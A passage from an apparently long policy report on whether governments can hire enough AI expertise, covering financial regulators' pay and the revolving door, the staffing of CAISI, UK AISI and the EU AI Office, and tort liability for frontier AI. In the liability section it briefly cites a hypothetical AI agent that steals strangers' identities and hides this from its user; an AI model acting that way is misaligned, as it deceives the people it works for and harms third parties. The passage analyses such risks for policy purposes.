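| 1998 | 12.5% | 7.1% | Stock market boom |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 6.8% | Boom peaks |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 6.4% | Share prices fall; the SEC introduces special pay rates |
| 2004 | 6.3% | | The SEC matches bank regulators' pay |
| 2005 | 7.5% | | |

The figures for 2004 and 2005 come from TheCorporateCounsel.net's *A Few Highlights of the SEC’s 2005 Annual Report* (2005), which adds that law firms tend to lose staff much faster.

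Turnover in 2004 was less than half its peak, but about 70% of the fall had already happened by the end of fiscal year 2001, before Congress passed the law. The SEC partly credited special pay rates, a smaller raise that began in March 2001. The end of the boom must also have helped, since private employers had fewer jobs to offer. The agency's budget then rose 39% for 2003, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). With more colleagues to share the work, staff might have stayed longer even at their old salaries.

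An earlier raise also helped for a while. In 1992, the SEC got permission to pay experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% extra, and its staffing problems eased. But from 1994, other federal employees received annual increases in their local pay supplements, which SEC staff on the special rates could not get. The SEC's pay advantage gradually disappeared and turnover rose again. This suggests that an agency needs to keep its pay competitive year after year.

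The longer record of the financial regulators is also mildly encouraging. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) found that the share of staff leaving nine of these agencies trended downwards between 1990 and 2006. Few people moved from one financial regulator to another, which suggests that similar pay limited competition for staff between them. But of the 15,627 employees who resigned or transferred, 86% left the federal government. The agencies told GAO that their main competitors for staff were private companies, whose pay they had never matched.

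Technical staff were harder to keep. GAO found that between 2000 and 2007, financial regulators lost 6.9% of their information technology specialists a year, compared with 5.6% at other federal agencies. They also lost a larger share of their financial analysts than other agencies did. Exemption from the General Schedule therefore did not remove the retention problem for information technology specialists, the group most like AI specialists. Higher pay may still have helped, since regulators' staff may have had better private offers than their counterparts elsewhere in government.

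Staff also wanted more than higher pay. In the GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), lawyers, accountants and examiners were much happier with their pay than in 2001, but less happy with their supervisors, with communication from management and with how the agency assessed their work. Managers at the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated two giant mortgage companies, replaced ordinary grades with wide pay bands. Government Executive's *Agency decides pay banding is not the answer* (2005) reports that employees objected because they wanted promotions as well as money.

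If Congress frees only one agency from the General Schedule, that agency may recruit largely from the rest of the government. The Transportation Security Administration, set up after the September 11 attacks, could pay its air marshals more than the General Schedule allowed. In fiscal year 2002, 599 police officers resigned from federal forces in the Washington area, and more than half of them became air marshals, according to Government Executive's *Better pay drove law officers to TSA, report says* (2003). An AI agency with similar freedom might draw computer scientists from the weapons laboratories or the intelligence services, which would strengthen the agency without adding to the government's overall expertise.

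It is harder to tell whether better pay led to better regulation. GAO had warned in *SEC Operations* (2002) that understaffing forced the SEC to react to problems instead of anticipating them, so keeping more staff should have helped. Yet after salaries had risen, the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's investment business in 2005 and investigated it in 2006, and both times missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Its inspector general later blamed staff inexperience, among other failings.

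The Office of Thrift Supervision, another regulator that could set its own pay, did worse. In 2006, it paid its San Francisco employees a local supplement of 46.7%, compared with 28.7% on the General Schedule. It supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two of the largest American lenders to fail in 2008, and Congress abolished it in 2010. The agency was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, which could switch to another regulator, so it had a reason to be lenient whatever the quality of its staff. Neither failure shows that lower salaries would have led to less harm, but higher pay cannot make up for a regulator's reluctance to enforce the rules.

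### Favours or skill: the revolving door

Pay also influences how staff behave while they are at an agency, because many expect to move to industry later. Critics of the revolving door fear that regulators are lenient with companies that might hire them. Its defenders argue that regulators have a reason to be strict, because strict enforcement demonstrates their skill to future employers. Researchers have found evidence for both views.

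Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal studied SEC lawyers who had brought civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Bond and Glode cite the study's finding that about a third of the lawyers left for the private sector, and that the tougher ones were more likely to do so. The researchers counted lawyers as tougher if they won larger damages relative to investors' losses, brought cases that also led to criminal proceedings, or named the company's chief executive as a defendant. This fits the idea that lawyers use strict enforcement to advertise their skill. However, the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

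Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found clearer signs of favours at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them than to other applicants. They were also more generous to companies that might have hired them but did not, and most generous in years when those companies were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker applications.

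David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced bank supervisors' careers through a large set of public CVs. Supervisors left for the private sector more often when banks were doing well, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Highly educated staff stayed for shorter periods, and the difference grew over time. More people moved in both directions between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, departures should have been most common where enforcement was weak.

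Lucca and his colleagues prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling, in which supervisors learn complicated rules that banks will later pay them to interpret. This gives supervisors a reason to favour complicated rules, which could harm the public, but no reason to be lenient.

Former regulators' work in their new jobs also provides some evidence. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial companies that hired former regulators as executives. In the quarter after such a hire, the company's risk fell and it did more to manage risk, especially if the recruit came from an agency that monitors risk directly. On the day the company announced the hire, its share price rose by about 0.6% more than its industry's. Investors might have valued either skill or connections, but the fall in risk suggests that the recruits knew something useful.

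SEC lawyers and patent examiners have different incentives. SEC lawyers often leave for law firms, which earn more from defending clients when enforcement is strict, and the lawyers can show their ability in open court. A patent examiner deals with one applicant at a time and makes decisions that few outsiders check. The risk of favours therefore seems greater when the future employer is the company under review and few outsiders can judge the work.

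Banning regulators from moving to industry would prevent some favours, but it would also remove one reason people join agencies. In Bond and Glode's account, young workers accept lower pay in regulation partly because they learn skills there, and those who become highly skilled then move to banking. If they could not move, agencies would have to pay more to recruit them. An agency that cannot raise salaries would have particular trouble replacing this benefit.

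### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Mexican experiment raised pay by a third, and the 2002 law let the SEC close a gap of up to 40% with other regulators, but AI companies pay several times what an agency can. The experience of financial regulators suggests that a raise could still help even if it fell short of company pay, since the SEC never tried to match law firms. However, SEC staff were especially frustrated that other government employees earned more for nearly the same work, and Congress could fix that cheaply. AI specialists mostly compare an agency with a company, so a similar raise might do less to attract or keep them.

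Pay limits may also do more harm in AI than Bond and Glode's account of finance implies. Someone who wants to work on public safety might take a $200,000 agency job over a $400,000 industry job, but is unlikely to take it over one paying $1 million. Industry also has some attractions besides pay. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who stayed in universities, point out that OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public can. If specialists would prefer the company even at equal pay, an agency should hire a few excellent people at more than industry rates, which the federal pay cap makes impossible.

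Unvested equity keeps people at AI companies, but Bond and Glode suggest that those who grow rich in the private sector may finish their careers in government, because they no longer care much about extra money but still care about public service. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 put many people in this position. An agency might therefore attract a wealthy senior researcher more easily than a new PhD with debts, even though the senior researcher gives up a much larger salary.

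The revolving door is riskier in AI than in finance because AI has fewer employers. The SEC oversaw about 8,000 brokerage firms and 7,500 investment advisers when it gained more freedom to set pay, so its staff could be strict with one company and still find work at many others. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government tester who wants to return to industry may be judging a likely future employer in every evaluation, as a patent examiner sometimes does.

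Unlike a patent examiner, an AI tester shows more skill by finding a flaw than by missing one. AI companies hire people to attack their own models, so a tester who breaks a safeguard may become more employable, much as a tough SEC lawyer does. This incentive to find flaws is weaker when the agency keeps its findings secret, or when the decision is whether to delay a release rather than whether a flaw exists.

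Some specialists turn down large sums for reasons of conscience, but they don't necessarily join the government. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back. Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Chandar and Frazier likewise chose universities, which offer more freedom to publish than most agencies do.

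Agencies also lose people who already want to work for them. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through her organisation. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, she disputes that pay alone keeps experienced technologists away and asks whether agencies could hire an interested candidate within two months. Many candidates take other jobs while they wait for an offer or a security check. Applications to the NobleReach Foundation, which places young technologists in public service, grew from 250 for the first group to 1,300 and then 3,000 for later groups.

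Both organisations exist to promote government careers, and expressing interest is easier than accepting a federal salary. The figures also don't show how many of the candidates could test a frontier model. But they suggest that an agency could recruit more technical staff by hiring faster, without waiting for Congress to raise the pay cap. The agency would still have to offer jobs that people expected to last. One research group at the US tax authority reported losing 63 employees who worked on AI in 2025, when the government was cutting its workforce heavily.

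## How much expertise the American, British and European AI bodies have

In late 2026, Britain had by far the largest team of government AI testers, although its top salaries were about the same as those at an American agency. The European Union had the strongest legal powers but few people to use them. The American centre, CAISI, had able staff, but senior officials made one of the year's biggest decisions about AI largely without them. Low pay makes recruitment harder for all three bodies, but it explains little of the difference between them.

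### The three bodies compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably about 30 | More than 100 technical staff | 36 officials enforcing the AI Act |
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year | About €46.5 million to set up the whole office in 2024 |
| Hiring rules | Generally US citizens only; simplified hiring for AI jobs | Can hire foreigners; extra allowance for technical skill | Generally EU citizens only; many fixed-term contracts |
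| Senior figures | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | First head came from within the Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines |
| Influence | Marginal in June 2026 | Close to the prime minister | Enforces the law itself |

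Reports of the funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI differ because only some count a loan to CAISI. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. ABC News counts only the money from Congress, whereas Transformer adds $5 million a year from the loan. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

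The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a much larger figure of £360 million (about $480 million), which would last five or six years at that rate. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The additional £120 million is about 16 times what Congress gives CAISI each year.

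Transformer also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, while The New York Times puts its total at roughly 100 employees. If Transformer used a similar figure for AISI, CAISI has around 30 staff.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, reports that enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026 with 36 officials at EU level. It adds that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 by 2030. The article does not specify which officials it counts. They are most likely those who supervise general-purpose models, because the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding, policy or promoting the use of AI.

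AI Founders expects such a small team to act mainly on complaints. This is a less serious weakness because national authorities enforce most of the rules for European hospitals and employers that use AI. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models, so the team could assign about three officials to each. But UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff studying much the same models.

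### What happened to the American centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, which would gut the institute. The plan targeted employees on probation, who are mostly recent hires and easy to dismiss. The institute was little more than a year old, so much of its staff would have been on probation.

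The administration was shrinking the whole federal workforce at the time. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety. However, the figure of 497 was for cuts planned across all of NIST, and the institute survived.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. CAISI kept the job of testing models, but the department's published mandate also required it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

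#### Collin Burns

In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Within days, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to Transformer, Burns was four days into the job, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still going through the formalities of joining.

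A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Fall had the scientific leadership the centre needed. Transformer attributes the change partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The two explanations are compatible, but the official one does not account for how quickly the department changed its mind.

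Burns probably took a large financial loss by leaving Anthropic about seven months before it went public, since he likely forfeited unvested equity. He was willing to work for a government salary, but the government turned him away.

#### The halt to published evaluations

For a few weeks, CAISI's role seemed to be growing. In May, it agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and the administration renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a web page section about the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reports.

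In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. One of these agencies, the National Security Agency, employs many of the government's best hackers, and its director may decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

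Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help attackers. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. He argued that AI companies and outside researchers benefit from CAISI's findings, and that its reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

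The halt was only partial. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on that model's successor, GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The centre assessed a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, with UK AISI. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt appears to have applied mainly to American models, the ones the centre gets to test before release.

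#### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and that Fall had received a briefing on what the models could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

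Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models, which became available again on 1 July.

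In this case the government had experts who had examined the product, and paying them more would not have given them more say in the decision. The argument from new technologies assumes instead that governments make poor decisions because they lack experts.

#### Fall's resignation and after

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

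The centre has since lost more staff and taken its new name, CAISSI. Two former officials told ABC News that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think working more closely with the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from a council of scientific advisers.

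Its current mandate, as published by NIST, still relies on voluntary agreements and gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

### How Britain built a larger team

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023, a few months after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told The New York Times that even they were surprised by how fast AI was developing. The institute has since kept its budget and main task through a change of governing party and two more prime ministers.

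Its senior recruits came from industry and government. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI could not easily recruit a British researcher, because US federal agencies can generally hire only US citizens.

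Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some describe their work as a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to possibly $900 billion in May 2026.

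These sacrifices show that a government can recruit good people on about $195,000 a year, but those people eventually leave their posts. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that Leung gave up her full-time jobs for personal reasons, though she remains an adviser and vice-chair. By the end of November, the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI.

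The institute has more influence than its lack of legal power would suggest. While in charge of its technical work, Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser for most of 2026. The institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, advertises "direct lines to No. 10". According to Transformer, the institute also contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre. Computer Weekly reports that the government is moving it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

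This resembles the American centre's new link to the White House, which alarmed critics. But the British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, whereas the White House told CAISI to stop reporting on such models. A prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could still give the same order, because the institute has no legal independence.

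Voluntary access also limits what the staff can do. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing, but Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from it until after release. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. The institute, however, claims privileged access to companies' development approaches. It probably sees some of their methods but not the details.

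The institute also cannot stop a release. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that its testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government was discussing further policy. The example is weak evidence of the testers' skill, because the institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But even if it had found the problem, it could only have asked xAI to fix it.

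### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office can legally require much of what UK AISI has to request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, including technical documentation on how the models were trained. It can also evaluate a model itself and require access to the source code to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

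These powers give the office access but not expertise, and it has less freedom than UK AISI in choosing its staff. The Commission hires many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who must usually be EU citizens and can often stay for only six years. The citizenship requirement excludes many of the American and British researchers who have worked on frontier models, and the pay is lower than at either of the other bodies.

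The law also gives the office a recruiting advantage, because a specialist who wants to influence how companies behave may prefer to work for a body that can order changes rather than only suggest them. How much this helps will depend on whether the Commission uses its powers, which had been in force for only four months by December 2026.

### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is a much larger attempt to solve the American government's recruitment problem. OPM, the federal personnel office, announced it in December 2025 and plans to recruit cohorts of 1,000 fellows, many of them early in their careers, for technical jobs lasting one or two years. OPM hires the fellows centrally, and managers from the private sector lead them once they join an agency.

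The design addresses several complaints about government work. Agencies do not each have to run their own recruitment, and fellows can return to industry before giving up many years of higher pay. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or 35 for every place. Their think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration.

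Most of the evidence for what the programme has delivered is this early interest. Like the Tech Talent Project's figures, it does not show how many people would take a job or could test a frontier model. Most agencies need people to modernise their software and put AI to use, so even a full cohort might include few of the specialists CAISI wants.

Agencies also have to pay the fellows' salaries. Salvador and colleagues propose that Congress contribute $50 million to cover a third of the salaries, which implies an average salary of $150,000. OPM planned teams of 30 to 40 fellows at most large agencies. A team of 30 would double CAISI's staff but, at that salary, cost $4.5 million a year, almost a third of the centre's 2026 funds.

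Salvador and colleagues also suggest a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This would avoid most of the pay gap. The reserve would not suit testing frontier models, though, because a reservist from OpenAI could hardly evaluate OpenAI's products or see its competitors' secrets.

### Which constraint matters most in each body

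Low pay, slow or restrictive hiring, a small budget or a lack of political trust can cause a shortage of expertise. Such a constraint is binding if easing it alone would give the government noticeably more usable expertise.

At CAISI, a lack of political trust is a more immediate constraint than pay. The department rejected a director who was willing to accept federal pay, and senior officials took little notice of the tests the centre's staff ran. If salaries rose but trust did not, the government could still ignore the centre's advice. Distrust may also deter applicants, who can see what happened to Burns. Transformer expects that a law establishing the centre and its duties would make it more stable and so help it attract talent.

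Burns's case shows that pay was not the only obstacle. It doesn't show how many other specialists refused government jobs over money, because such refusals rarely make the news. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He said that CAISI needed resources to bring talented people in for tours of duty, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

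CAISI's budget is a second constraint, and it limits what higher pay could achieve. At the federal pay cap, $10 million would cover 50 salaries and leave nothing for computing power or benefits. At $450,000 a person, roughly what Anthropic spends per employee excluding equity, it would cover 22 people. If Congress lifted the cap without increasing the budget, the centre could employ better specialists, but fewer of them.

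Both parties in Congress seem willing to spend more. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer points to a rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

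Hiring procedure seems to constrain CAISI less than is commonly thought. Through 2028, agencies can fill technical AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. Salvador and colleagues think attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them. Offers and security checks may still take months.

In Britain, pay is probably the biggest constraint on hiring. The government has given UK AISI money, flexible hiring rules and access to the prime minister, but The New York Times still describes recruitment as a challenge. Government salaries have a similar ceiling in Britain and the United States, so the ceiling cannot explain why UK AISI has three times the staff of its American counterpart. The gap between government and industry pay may be smaller in Britain, because AI companies tend to pay less in London than in San Francisco. But Britain would have more to gain than the United States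 from a higher salary limit, because it has solved most of the other problems.

The EU AI Office lacks posts more than it lacks authority or trust. If each extra official cost €120,000 a year, raising the team from 36 to 160 would add about €15 million to the annual bill, which the EU could easily afford. But the Commission might fill the new posts with lawyers and policy officials, who are easier to find on its salaries. To hire people who can test a frontier model, it would probably also have to raise pay and relax its citizenship rule.

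## Whether a less expert regulator is a reason to prefer liability for frontier AI

A government that cannot hire enough AI specialists could leave safety decisions to developers and make them pay for any harm. Developers would then have a reason to use their expertise to prevent harm, and courts could manage with less expertise than a regulator needs. But this works mainly for harm that victims can trace to a model and that the company can afford to pay for. Regulators' lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to add liability to regulation, but not to rely on liability to prevent catastrophes.

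### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is the best-known advocate of governing frontier AI mainly through liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil starts from the fact that developers put other people at risk without paying for it. A developer earns the revenue from a powerful model, while strangers would bear most of the loss if the model helped terrorists make a biological weapon. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage each tonne does, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a decision inside an AI company. Weil would therefore make the company pay for harm if it occurs.

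Weil writes that government agencies are "poorly positioned to understand frontier AI technology" compared with the companies that train the models. He expects even highly capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules work well for getting companies to adopt precautions that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

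A year later, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil wrote that governments' limited expertise "actually strengthens rather than undermines the case for liability". He added that liability does not require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because developers would pay little if their models turned out to be safe and a lot if they did not.

Weil favours strict liability, under which being careful is no defence. American law already applies this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when people take every reasonable precaution. He expects courts applying negligence to ask questions that are too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, a court might check whether an AI company used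 well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

### Lawyers who share the premise but not the conclusion

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They too expect "significant asymmetries in information and technical competence" between regulators and AI companies, and they see this as a reason to keep lawsuits alongside regulation, since a court can judge a case on its facts without having to predict the technology. But they also doubt that judges and juries know enough to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

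Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of the three, has since gone further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes an enormous gap in expertise between frontier developers and almost everyone else, including regulators, courts, potential victims and academic experts in machine learning. Many people at the leading independent testing organisations used to work for the developers, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still have a financial stake in them. A victim may therefore struggle to find an expert witness who is competent and willing to testify.

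Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits against developers. He gives regulators' limited competence as one reason to keep lawsuits as a backstop even after a government passes strong regulation. But he also concludes that such regulation is "urgently required", because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for them.

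In September 2024, he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, he had changed his mind because dangerous capabilities were emerging. He still thought people understood little about AI safety, and he was no more optimistic about regulators' expertise.

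### What a court has to know

Courts know less about AI than a specialist agency does. Relying on liability instead of regulation makes sense only if courts need less expertise than an agency would, and whether they do depends on the liability rule.

| Tool | What a public body has to decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether the AI system caused the harm, and how large the loss was | After the harm |
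| Negligence | The same, plus what reasonable care was and whether it would have prevented the harm | After the harm |
| Extra damages for near misses | How likely a catastrophe was, and how bad it would have been | After a smaller harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Which developers must insure, and for how much | Before release |
| Safety rules | Which precautions are worth their cost | Before release |

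Strict liability can make a court's job much easier. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides this from the user. Under current law in Rhode Island, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would require them to prove only that a human who did the same would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen what it did. A jury could decide both questions without knowing how developers train models.

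Under negligence, a court again needs to know what good safety practice is. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. If the case goes to trial before a jury, jurors may have to decide how much testing was enough, which could be hard even for an expert agency. Fathom, which promotes independent auditing of AI, points out that jurors could be judging a company's choice from ten years earlier, when the field was very different.

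Ramakrishnan would reduce this difficulty with what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. A jury could infer that the developer was negligent from the model's behaviour alone, for example if it had encouraged a user to commit suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Victims could then sue without an expert witness, though a jury would still have to assess any technical defence the developer offered. Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. He thinks a company that defended itself by saying it could not have made its model any safer would be inviting the jury to punish it.

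Strict liability also requires more expertise than it appears to, because a victim must still prove that the model caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Judges often accept weaker evidence of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan suspects they would still weigh carelessness under strict liability, but less openly.

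Lawmakers would also have to decide which harms to cover. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused a useful skill, it might stop its model from teaching that skill. Lawmakers could restrict strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but then a court would have to decide whether finding flaws in software is one of them. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) largely avoids this question by applying strict liability to frontier developers that cause catastrophic harm. A court would then have to measure the harm, which is easier than classifying a capability.

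Under strict liability, developers pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefits, so they may be too cautious. Weil proposes subsidising the forms of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse, say, useful questions about safe doses of a medicine. The government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and deciding which ones would take a great deal of expertise. The government could therefore still need AI specialists under strict liability, to run subsidies rather than write safety rules.

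### What developers would choose to find out

Liability may also make developers less willing to investigate their own models. A company that tests for a danger and records the results can use them to show that it was careful, but a victim's lawyers can also use them to show that the company knew about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate, or replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks, so that evidence of carelessness matters less.

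Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, because proof that a model can cause harm would still help victims win. Strict liability could even encourage riskier releases. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs that connect the model to a cyberattack, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court could at least hold the careless release against the developer.

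This weakens the case for liability as a response to shared ignorance. The threat of paying damages may push companies to find safer methods, as Weil expects, but it also gives them a reason to avoid learning how dangerous their current models are. In a separate post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability alone is not an effective way to fund knowledge that benefits everyone, including AI safety research.

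### Harm too large to pay for

A catastrophe could leave even a rich developer judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence in this situation. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. The company can choose between three safety programmes, and the table shows what each would cost the company and society.

| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
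|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

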